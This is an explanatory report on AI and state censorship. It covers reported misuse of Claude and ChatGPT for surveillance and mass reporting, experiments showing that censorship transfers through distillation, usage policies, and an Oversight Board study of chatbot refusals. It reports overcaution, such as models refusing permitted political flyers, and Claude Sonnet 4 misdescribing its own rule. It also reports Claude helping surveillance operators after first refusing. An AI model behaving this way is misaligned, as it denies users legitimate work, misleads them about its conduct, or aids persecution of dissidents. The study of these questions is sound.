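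Two of Anthropic's September cases suggest that more than one official has used false reporting. GTG-14010, which tracked and tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria, also planned mass reporting against Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. In Iran, a unit of GTG-34007 used Claude to build a program for filing mass reports on Telegram. Anthropic has high confidence that the unit was associated with Iran's domestic security forces. Claude had refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it did not refuse many of the requests for surveillance software. Its training on sensitive topics may have made it better at recognising politics in prose than in code.

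### How far to trust the companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with Chinese AI companies and want things from the US government. Anthropic argued in its February accusation that harvesting "reinforce[s] the rationale for export controls" on advanced chips. Anthropic also faced criticism over its own use of other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that the accusation met with scepticism and notes that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

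OpenAI has an even more direct commercial interest in its June 2026 publication, because most of it concerns campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself. The company presents its work as a defence of "democratic AI".

The Chinese critics have their own interests. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a *Global Times* article, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying harvested conversations with Claude. Chen and Li make the stronger objection that the US agencies published no evidence with their advisory. That objection also applies to Anthropic's account of the censorship requests, which outsiders have to take on trust.

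These interests are more likely to have affected what the companies emphasised than to have led them to invent cases. Lambert noticed, for example, that Anthropic put DeepSeek first in its February post although DeepSeek had collected much less than the others, and he thought this was because Americans know its name. Anthropic also has more to gain from describing DeepSeek's requests as preparation for censorship than as ordinary compliance with Chinese law, though the two may be the same thing.

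Outside evidence supports some of the cases of direct use. The status report on Takaichi included a rare hashtag, which OpenAI found on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The same user described a campaign to spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, had described the same hoax in 2023. That year, journalists from the network Forbidden Stories had also reported on a leaked S2T brochure, and Anthropic says the capabilities in it closely match what it saw. No comparable evidence supports the claim about DeepSeek's censorship requests.

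The cases also can't show how common this is. Neither company offers its models in China, so they catch only people who go to some trouble to use an American product. They can't see a censor who runs a model locally. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, not typical.

The table gives each company's confidence about who was responsible, which is separate from its confidence about what they did. "No training use reported" is weak evidence that no training use occurred, because a developer can rarely observe such use.

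| Case | State actor? | What the model did | Confidence about who was responsible | What happened to the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Anthropic, February 2026) | Private company; no evidence of state direction | Wrote "censorship-safe alternatives" | High | Likely kept for training, but unconfirmed |
| GTG-14022 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Contractor for government clients | Scored and reworded news for briefings | Medium | Went into briefings; no training use reported |
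| GTG-14021 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Linked to local police and state security | Wrote monitoring reports; named ten people for "control" after first refusing | No level given | Went into reports; no training use reported |
| GTG-54009 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Commercial vendor | Labelled social media users by political leaning; wrote invented posts | No level given | Possibly kept for training |
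| GTG-14010 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Contractor for Chinese state security | Helped plan mass reporting of Uyghur journalists | Low | Went into plans; no training use reported |
| GTG-34007 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Iranian domestic security units | Helped build a mass-reporting program | High | Became working software; no training use reported |
| Social media "probe" (OpenAI, October 2025) | User claimed a government client | Helped with plans and promotional material | Unverified | Went into documents; no training use reported |
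| Uyghur travel warnings (OpenAI, October 2025) | User connected to a government entity | Helped write a proposal | "Likely" | Went into a proposal; no training use reported |
| "Cyber special operations" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Edited status reports, including accounts of false reporting | No level given | Went into status reports; no training use reported |
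| Opinion surveillance concept (OpenAI, June 2026) | Possibly connected to public security | Gave general advice on data storage | Affiliation not established | Unknown; no training use reported |

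## What would a censor gain from training on harvested outputs?

If DeepSeek did train a chatbot on Claude's "censorship-safe alternatives", its gain depended on what the chatbot could learn from them and on what DeepSeek could have used instead. Across several experiments, how much a model learned to censor depended mostly on whether its training text dealt with politics. Some models became censored after a few dozen examples, while others hardly changed after training on hundreds of thousands of outputs from a censored model.

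### When the training text is political

The most direct test is *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model. The researchers collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 either refused or answered with a stock reply favourable to China. They dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety training would not explain R1's behaviour.

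The researchers then added some of R1's answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the combined set. With 30 of these answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), while its scores on maths and science tests changed little. With only ten, it censored 82%. This rose to 98.5% when the researchers replaced each of the ten answers with the same standard refusal, presumably because one repeated sentence is easier to learn than ten different evasions.

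The student model also began to censor Chinese political subjects other than Taiwan, and it more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. A company that wanted to censor only Taiwan would have had to correct both effects. The experiment covered one subject and one student model, which was itself Chinese and may have been easier to train to censor for that reason.

Training on state news can shift a model's answers without any teacher model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, started with Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, on one of three collections: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages.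 They then gave every version the same English-language training in answering questions.

The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and compared its answers with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. The other two collections also raised the figure, but by less. After 64,000 scripted articles, the most the researchers used, the model described China as a democratic country, while the original had described it as autocratic.

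The experiment used news articles rather than a model's outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about harvesting. Llama 2 is an old model, though Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. They note that they can't know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) gave popular chatbots the same prompts in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and in traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar were identical, so translation could not explain any difference. ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" between the Uyghurs and the Han majority when asked in simplified characters, but described oppression and mass detention when asked in traditional ones. They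 found censorship bias in every model they tested and attribute it to training text that had already passed through Chinese censorship.

An audit of finished models can't prove that cause, but the Llama experiment makes it more believable. The problem doesn't seem to be fading, since Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, later found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media more often than the models in the original study did.

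### When the training text is about something else

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models using about 800,000 samples. *R1dacted* tested all six on 10,000 questions chosen because R1 had censored them, and the smaller models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Most of these cases concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the researchers suspect that some censored answers had got into the training data.

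CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models for businesses, found something similar in finance. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the 1980 massacre in Gwangju, South Korea. Four AI models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap between the two scores in a pair shows whether a model avoids China's sensitive subjects in particular or difficult subjects in general.

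On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, DeepSeek's average gap was 45 points. The student's average gap was −1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for gpt-oss before the training. Across all 152 pairs, which included events such as a freeze on bank deposits in Henan province, DeepSeek's average gap was 32 points, while the original gpt-oss and its two finance-trained versions had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points.

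CTGT sells distilled models to customers who worry about this kind of contamination, so a reassuring result is good for its business. It told Semafor, for *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026), that the models it sells don't use Chinese ones. It also published its questions, code and models, so others can check the result. Semafor notes that the test covers a single pairing of models and doesn't explain why the censorship failed to transfer. The headline goes further than the evidence, because the student model was uncensored from the start and no censorship was undone.

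Two weeks later, Staunstrup (2026) used the same study as evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, he told Swedish readers that a model trained only on a Chinese AI's answers can inherit Beijing's censorship. He added that the censorship did not always transfer in full, but the student model in the study showed no sign of it. The research he linked to was Semafor's account of the CTGT test, so his article is not separate evidence of inheritance.

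*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026), a blog post, provides evidence that a model trained on another model's answers can inherit its denial of facts. Conmy had Qwen 3.5 answer 20,000 general prompts, removed the only four items that another model flagged as sensitive to China, and trained a small Llama model on the rest. In a test on sensitive Chinese subjects, Qwen denied about 44% of documented facts. The Llama model denied about 35% after the training, compared with about 1% before.

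Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. When Qwen answered them, the student's rate rose to 48%. When Google's Gemma answered them honestly, it fell to about 5%. Some of the original 35% may have been a small model's ordinary mistakes, which honest answers on the same subjects would also tend to correct. Even so, the effect is large for training text that was almost entirely about other things.

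### What could reconcile the results

Subject matter explains the results of the Taiwan and finance experiments and why censorship nearly disappeared from DeepSeek's smaller models, but it doesn't explain Conmy's result as easily.

The "general" prompts may be less neutral than they look. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that broader political content, with no mention of China, may be causing the transfer. If Qwen is evasive or deferential about governments in general, filtering out mentions of China won't remove those answers. A model trained on financial calculations would have far fewer chances to learn this habit.

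The student models also differed in their prior training. CTGT's gpt-oss already had a settled way of answering questions about China, and the option-pricing exercises had little in them that would change it. Conmy used a Llama model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It had to learn its whole manner of answering from Qwen, and may have picked up some of Qwen's politics in the process.

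The tests also measured different things. *R1dacted* counted refusals and stock replies, so a student that denied a documented fact might have passed as uncensored, whereas Conmy counted such denials. Putting his 90 test questions to DeepSeek's distilled models and to CTGT's student would cost little and would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in what was measured.

Other research supports the idea that a model can pass on a tendency through text that never mentions it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a model to accept a risk of harming people when this served its task, and another version to avoid the risk. Both versions then answered the same science questions correctly, and Tang and Yen trained other models on each set of answers. In a later test about running a business, a model from IBM's Granite family avoided the harmful choice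 52% of the time when trained on the cautious version's answers, and 28% when trained on the other version's.

Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of word fragments where the two teachers would have continued differently. These were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these fragments out of the training closed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for a Qwen student. The effect was much weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, so it isn't a general law of distillation.

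Filtering by topic may fail for a related reason. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a student model that inherited its teacher's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Removing the prompts that involved dates, about 7% of them, had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but using another model's answers got rid of the habit. Without examples of the right behaviour, the student seems to have inferred how to behave from whatever else it had learned about its teacher, much as Conmy's student did until it saw honest answers about China.

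A student model can also pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, an effect Anthropic calls subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises an example in which the trait was a fondness for owls. This effect is probably less important here because it rarely happens unless teacher and student start from the same underlying model, and a censor training its own model on Claude's replies wouldn't meet that condition.

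| Experiment | Training text | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1dacted* (Taiwan) | 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan |
| Waight and colleagues | 6,400 state-scripted news articles | Llama 2, 13 billion | More favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time |
| *R1dacted* (DeepSeek's own models) | About 800,000 samples from R1 | Six Qwen and Llama models | Censored at most 0.30% of the questions R1 censored |
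| Yu and colleagues | Financial reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | No significant change |
| Conmy | 20,000 general answers | Llama 3.2, 3 billion, not yet an assistant | Denied about 35% of documented facts, up from about 1% |
| Conmy | The same, plus 660 honest answers about China | The same | Denied about 5% |

### Lost safeguards and copied ones

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models trained on harvested Claude outputs are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. A censor could still copy careful handling on purpose, because whoever harvests the outputs chooses the questions and which answers to keep. A company that collects solutions to coding problems will see few refusals and can discard those it gets, so the model it trains has almost no refusals to learn from. To train a model to avoid a topic such as dissidents, a censor could ask Claude about them and keep every evasive reply.

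DeepSeek's smaller models show how this kind of loss happens. R1's political evasions counted as a safeguard under Chinese rules, but they almost vanished in the smaller models, which DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. The Taiwan experiment restored the evasions with 30 answers.

Anthropic's claim needs some qualification, because a student model can learn a little caution from text that contains no refusals. Training on outputs from Tang and Yen's cautious Qwen teacher made all three of its students more reluctant to risk harm. Refusals of plainly harmful requests didn't follow the same pattern, but this was a weak test of whether refusals transfer, because the two teachers refused such requests at about the same rate.

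A model trained on harvested outputs can't learn the original developer's filters and account checks, because those safeguards work outside the model that produced the outputs.

### What a censor can already get

If 30 examples are enough to copy a behaviour, a censor doesn't need to harvest 150,000. The censor may not need a foreign model's outputs at all, because a few employees could write 30 answers about Taiwan in a day or two.

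Chinese companies already hold much more than that. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports from 2024 that China's internet regulator, the CAC, expects developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, far above the minimums in the national standard. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. Even a set of 5,000 would therefore include about 2,500 political prompts, enough to cover more than 80 subjects at 30 prompts each.

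Domestic labels are also plentiful. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) mentions ChineseSafe, a collection of 205,000 items that treats political content as a safety category. Ryan and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 3,000 recruitment firms supplied censorship staff in 2025. Those staff correct the software as part of their work. Finished filters also exist. In tests for *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its model could answer.

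A censor that wants bland replies rather than refusals can collect them from a Chinese model. About 97% of R1's censored answers were stock replies, and because R1 is open-weight, anybody can generate more without a fraudulent account. Newer models censor more subtly. When Yu and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash about the famine during the Great Leap Forward, it blamed bad weather and mismanagement, declined to give a death toll and praised the government's later attention to food security. When asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin and gave a figure of three to five million dead, so it can evidently explain a famine when allowed to.

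Cost would hardly deter a censor. In a companion experiment on another trait, Conmy paid about $3 for 20,000 replies from an open-weight model and $30 to train a student model on them. A Chinese content reviewer earns at least ten times as much in a month.

State bodies already use local models for more sensitive work than this. Ryan and colleagues describe a county police bureau in Gansu whose DeepSeek-based platform analyses suspects' movements and vehicles, and a provincial prison authority that uses DeepSeek to profile inmates. The law-enforcement user in OpenAI's February case also described operations that ran AI models locally. An agency that trusts DeepSeek with police records has little reason to risk sending its list of forbidden subjects to an American company, although these cases don't prove that the models are good at censorship.

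An American model's ordinary answers could even set a censor back, since Conmy's 660 honest answers removed most of his student's bias.

Some American models' answers are more useful to a censor. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports tests by Meta's Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. The Board asked ten models, most of them American, for political criticism of governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump.

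Replies like these would suit a censor well, but the supply is unreliable. Two of the models in the Board's test, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the political requests. In *InfoOps Bench*, the newer Claude Opus 5 went along with 83% of claims critical of China and only 70% of harmless ones. A censor who depended on an American model's excessive caution could lose that supply at the next update.

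### Better evasions and less work

The best argument for a larger gain is that a stronger model could supply thousands of good, varied evasions. A refusal is easy to write and can be reused for every question, but a good evasion has to fit the question, sound informed and leave out the right fact without drawing attention to the gap. The reply about Mill Lane's water supply would fool few people if it appeared word for word under every complaint. Varied examples might also help a student model learn a rule instead of just memorising a phrase.

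DeepSeek's requests to Claude fit this argument, since somebody there apparently thought Claude's evasions were better or more convenient than those of DeepSeek's own models. But that preference doesn't show how much of the difference a student model would learn. None of the transfer experiments compared evasions from a strong teacher with those from a weaker one.

In CTGT's finance tests, a student model trained on gpt-oss's own corrected work scored the same as one that learned from DeepSeek. If evasion works the same way, a censor could ask its existing model for several drafts, have a reviewer correct them and train on the result, instead of harvesting another model's outputs. It may not work the same way, because a reviewer can check a calculation against a right answer but has to judge an evasion by taste.

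Harvesting outputs from an American company would save a censor little extra labour. Reviewers who now write or check thousands of answers would have less to do if a model drafted them, but almost any competent model would save most of that time. Any further saving would depend on how much better Claude's drafts were than DeepSeek's, and the censor would also have to put effort into hiding its accounts.

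### Languages that Chinese models handle badly

China's domestic systems are weakest in minority languages. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models perform poorly in these languages because the markets are small. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans and 6 million Mongolians in a population of 1.4 billion, and not all of them use their group's language. Posts in these languages can escape systems built for Chinese. Companies still advertise for human reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan.

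Censorship that a developer has trained into a model also weakens outside the model's main languages. *R1dacted* reports that R1 censored 99.6% of its translated questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The study didn't include Uyghur or Tibetan, but R1 is unlikely to be stricter in those.

China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, has made the gap more awkward for the state because it includes a duty to delete and report material that undermines ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that AI cannot yet meet this demand. In tests for their essay, models still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. Lopez and Ottinger also conclude that the state's progress with minority languages isn't reaching the commercial models that people use.

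Those tests show that safety training is thin in these languages, but they don't measure how well a monitoring system could find a forbidden post. That depends on understanding the text, and a model that readily writes abuse in Kazakh could also be good at recognising it.

The Chinese state is funding its own language models for minority languages. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University of China to build models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Ryan and colleagues quote its plan for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect posts, follow trends and issue warnings. The laboratory shares language data with six regional universities, and it wants to monitor the same languages abroad, in countries that belong to China's Belt and Road Initiative. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms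 company, advertised for help moving a Tibetan model onto Huawei chips. This evidence comes from plans, tenders and the laboratory's own claims, so it is a better guide to the state's intentions than to how well any of it works.

Harvested outputs could fill the gap sooner if an American model understood Uyghur much better than DeepSeek does, but it isn't clear that any does. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) tests Chinese and Western open models on languages including Uyghur, Tibetan, Kazakh and Mongolian, and suggests that models may be growing more alike as they exhaust the same public datasets. If so, an American model would be weak in the languages where a Chinese model trained on its outputs needs the most help.

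A censor may not need foreign labels, because it could translate Uyghur posts into Chinese and run them through the classifiers it already has. A state translation bureau developed translation software for seven minority languages in 2019 and 2020, long before the current models. Translation loses puns and religious allusions, which may be exactly what the censor is looking for, but the classifiers would still catch a plain call to gather. If an American model translates Uyghur better, harvesting its translations could be valuable, but the censor would be copying the model's command of the language rather than its training on sensitive subjects.

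### How to measure the gain

Asking whether harvested outputs can train a censor's model won't settle much, since the Taiwan experiment suggests that almost any suitable text can. The useful comparison is between the best model a censor could build with harvested text and the best it could build without it, for the same money:

$$G = S(\text{own data} + \text{harvested outputs}) - S(\text{own data} + \text{domestic outputs})$$

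Here *S* is the student's score on new material, and "domestic outputs" come from a Chinese open-weight model following the same written rule. Leaving out the censor's own data would overstate the benefit of harvesting, because every real platform already has some. The cost of the harvested text should include the cost of collecting it undetected.

The right score depends on the job. For labelling, *S* could be the share of forbidden posts that the student finds at a fixed rate of false alarms. For rewriting, it would have to reflect both how many claims survive and whether readers notice that anything is missing. To measure labour, researchers could record how many hours of human correction each version needs to reach the same standard.

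Researchers could test this without building a tool for a real censor by forbidding an invented subject, such as Deputy Mayor Petrie's car wash, and measuring how well each student model learns to find or avoid it. They would need to repeat the test in Mandarin, Uyghur, Tibetan, Kazakh and Mongolian, with native speakers as judges, because an average across languages would hide the cases where harvesting might matter most.

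Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. On the present evidence, *G* is probably close to zero for labels and refusals in Mandarin, because a censor already has plenty of both. It could be somewhat higher for fluent evasions, at least until Chinese models catch up. *G* is hard even to guess for Uyghur and Tibetan, because it depends on how well the best American models read those languages.

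## Can a model tell a censor's request from a moderator's?

Four people send a chatbot complaints about Mill Lane's water supply. Each asks it to mark every sentence that accuses a named official of wrongdoing and to rewrite the complaint without the accusation. The first is a volunteer who moderates the town's message board and fears a libel suit. The second studies censorship and wants to see whether the marked posts are the ones that later disappear. The third lives on Mill Lane and is sending her own draft because the police could arrest her for it. The fourth works for a contractor that Deputy Mayor Petrie's office has hired to clean up the board before Friday's meeting.

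The same answer would serve all four. Most of what separates them lies outside the conversation.

| Who is asking | What the model can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Forum moderator | The board's rule against unproven accusations; a claim to be a moderator; other people's posts | Whether the board published the rule, and whether an official asked for the removals |
| Censorship researcher | A censor's own rule, perhaps copied from a leak; a claim to be a researcher; other people's posts | Whether the labels will go into a paper or a filter |
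| Writer at risk | A question about what the authorities might object to; one draft; often no stated role | Whether she wrote the draft, and what could happen to her |
| Government contractor | Whatever rule and role the contractor chooses to give; other people's posts | Who the client is, what happens to the posts, and what the contractor's other accounts are doing |

A user's stated role is weak evidence because anyone can claim one. The rule the model is asked to apply is better evidence, but it can mislead, since a researcher studying censorship needs to apply the censor's rule exactly as written. When China Media Project's researchers tested the instruction from the leaked news collection, the chatbots received exactly what the collection's makers would have sent.

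Some censors reveal who they are. The operators of GTG-14022 told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. A model could treat that instruction as grounds for refusing, but other operators can leave it out.

The output a user requests is often more revealing. A moderator needs to know which posts break a rule, but not where the people who wrote them live or which party they support. A request for those details, like the requests Anthropic found in the GTG-54009 case, suggests surveillance whatever role the user claims.

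A model built into someone else's software may have even less information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that a model used this way can't determine whether there is an end user other than the developer. Its labels could appear on a moderator's screen or go straight to a program that deletes posts.

The rule alone is hard to act on, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests to label posts about officials, and 20 come from government contractors. Half of the contractors openly ask for posts that "harm the image of officials". Among the other 980 people, 1% use the same phrase, including researchers and worried writers. If the model refuses every request containing the phrase, it will turn away ten contractors and about ten innocent people, and will help the other ten contractors.

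### The test in human rights law

Even if a model can't identify the requester, it can consider whether a government may legitimately enforce the rule. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. Its third paragraph lets a state restrict that freedom only by law and only where necessary to respect the rights or reputations of others or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals.

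Lawyers usually break this down into legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. Legality requires a published law precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The aim must be one the treaty lists. A restriction is necessary if it serves that aim and no milder measure would suffice, and proportionate if the damage to free expression isn't excessive for what it achieves.

Take two invented rules, one to remove posts that threaten a person with violence, and one to remove posts "harming the image of officials".

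| Part of the test | Threats of violence | "Harming the image of officials" |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Passes if the law defines a threat, though "Petrie will regret this" is still arguable | Fails, because nobody can know in advance whether a photograph of a dry tap would count |
| Legitimate aim | Passes, because it protects other people's rights | Doubtful, because Petrie has a personal reputation to protect, but embarrassment to the government is not on the list |
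| Necessity | Passes where removal helps to protect the target | Fails, because Petrie can answer the accusation, publish the records or sue for defamation |
| Proportionality | Passes if only the threat goes and the rest of the discussion stays | Fails, because true complaints go along with false ones |

The rule about officials is a clear case. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the UN committee that interprets the treaty considers laws that penalise criticism of authority incompatible with it.

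A model could work out much of this table from the wording of the rules, but it couldn't tell whether either rule was really law or how officials were using it. Petrie's office could cite the rule about threats to remove "Everyone come to the town hall on Friday at six" by claiming that the crowd meant to attack him. That removal would fail the test even though the rule's wording passes it.

The test applies to states, and a private forum has much more freedom to restrict speech. A knitting forum can ban all talk of politicians, and Mill Lane's board can ban unproven accusations against named people, although either ban would be alarming as a national law. So a model that held every requester to Article 19(3) would refuse the volunteer moderator. The test helps only once the model has reason to think a government is behind the rule.

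The treaty also does not bind every government. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. But the UN's guiding principles for business ask companies to respect human rights as far as they can where local law conflicts with those rights, so an AI developer has some basis for using the test even where a government ignores it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its products to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks the document, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The section containing this ban exempts content moderation, provided that it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. The volunteer moderator may therefore have posts labelled, but Petrie's contractor may not, even if they send identical text. The rule depends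 on who the client is, which is what Claude is least able to check.

Anthropic doesn't define "censor", so it isn't clear whether a police force may ask Claude to find death threats. It also isn't clear whether a private platform acts "on behalf of" a government when it deletes posts to avoid a fine, as Chinese platforms do every day. The clause covers finding content but doesn't mention softening it or writing evasive answers. DeepSeek's requests for "censorship-safe alternatives" would fit better under the policy's separate ban on using Claude's outputs to train another model without permission.

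Anthropic can also agree to different terms with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The policy does not list any restrictions that such a contract must keep, on censorship or anything else. In practice, Anthropic has held to some of its limits with the US government. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* describes frustration at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement over the section that contains the censorship clause, though the agencies complained mainly about the limits on surveillance.

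OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid using the company's services to interfere with people's exercise of human rights. That would cover much state censorship, but the policies never use the word "censorship" and leave a reviewer to decide what counts. They also require OpenAI's approval for law enforcement, intelligence and national security uses. A police censor would need that approval, but a town's propaganda office might not consider itself any of the three.

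OpenAI's restriction on training covers labels, scores and rankings as well as text, and it applies even if the person who collects them never trains a model. The restriction is limited to models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own models or services. It would cover a chatbot trained to avoid politics, but might not cover a small classifier that finds complaints about Petrie.

The *Model Spec* comes closer to the subject, because in it OpenAI commits to never letting its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and to not allowing their use for "eroding participation in civic processes". Removing the town hall invitation from a neighbour's post would seem to do that. However, these commitments are in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers and which comes before the instructions to the model.

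Those instructions rank OpenAI's fixed rules above the developer's wishes, and the developer's above the user's. OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom on the theory that those who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. This theory is reasonable for a gaming forum but fails for a state censor, whose users have no competitor to switch to.

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*. A University of Oxford commentary notes that the constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help any group seize illegitimate control over society, and that some of its other standards overlap with human rights such as access to information and political freedom. The absolute prohibition covers something far larger than a county office removing posts from a message board, so Claude would have to use judgement for most censorship requests. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour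 may not always match the document.

### When models refuse to criticise governments

A model can also suppress speech when no censor is using it. The Oversight Board's study of refusals tested whether one country's laws against criticising the authorities affect what models will write for people in another country.

In March 2026, the Oversight Board put seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for political criticism in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a government. The other two asked for an argument or a limerick in favour of violence.

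The requests concerned five places that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, the requests covered four targets, including a named leader and the government as a whole. The researchers sent every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and turned off the extra filters offered by the cloud companies hosting the models. They collected 13,524 answers.

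The Board sorted these into refusals and compliance using a version of CoPE, the policy-following classifier, which agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal, so the figures include some soft censorship.

The two groups differed only in requests for criticism, where the models refused 34% for the restrictive group and 14% for the other. For both groups, the models refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests involving violence, so a general reluctance to discuss certain countries doesn't explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because the Board's statistical analysis put the odds of refusal about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, with a plausible range of 2.75 to 27.

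The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks from eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

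GPT-5.2 was cautious about everyone, which is inconvenient but not a political bias. Google's two models behaved very differently from each other, so a company's general policy can't fully explain its models' behavior.

Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer about the King of Thailand, saying it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting the monarch. Thai law doesn't apply to someone protesting in Brisbane. Claude Sonnet 4, refusing a flyer about Turkey's president, claimed to have a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made all five flyers requested about King Charles III. The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and this one would have misled a user about what Claude would do.

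The law can't be the only cause, because Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. These models may have learned to treat anything related to a dispute with China as sensitive. The Board couldn't determine the cause, but lists training data, later alignment and companies' worries about liability as possibilities.

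The best defence of the refusals is that a protest flyer about the Thai king could put its author in prison. The models seemed to take this into account. When they advised against protesting in the restrictive group, 57% of their written reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive group. But a model could warn the user and still write the flyer, leaving the decision to the person taking the risk. Refusing also doesn't protect the Australian, who faces no such danger.

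Developers have said little in response. The Associated Press emailed several AI companies about the study and got no immediate replies, according to its article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) calls the problem real and describes it as censorship. The Board found no evidence that any government had ordered the refusals, so this isn't state censorship in the usual sense, but the effect on the person who wanted a flyer is partly the same.

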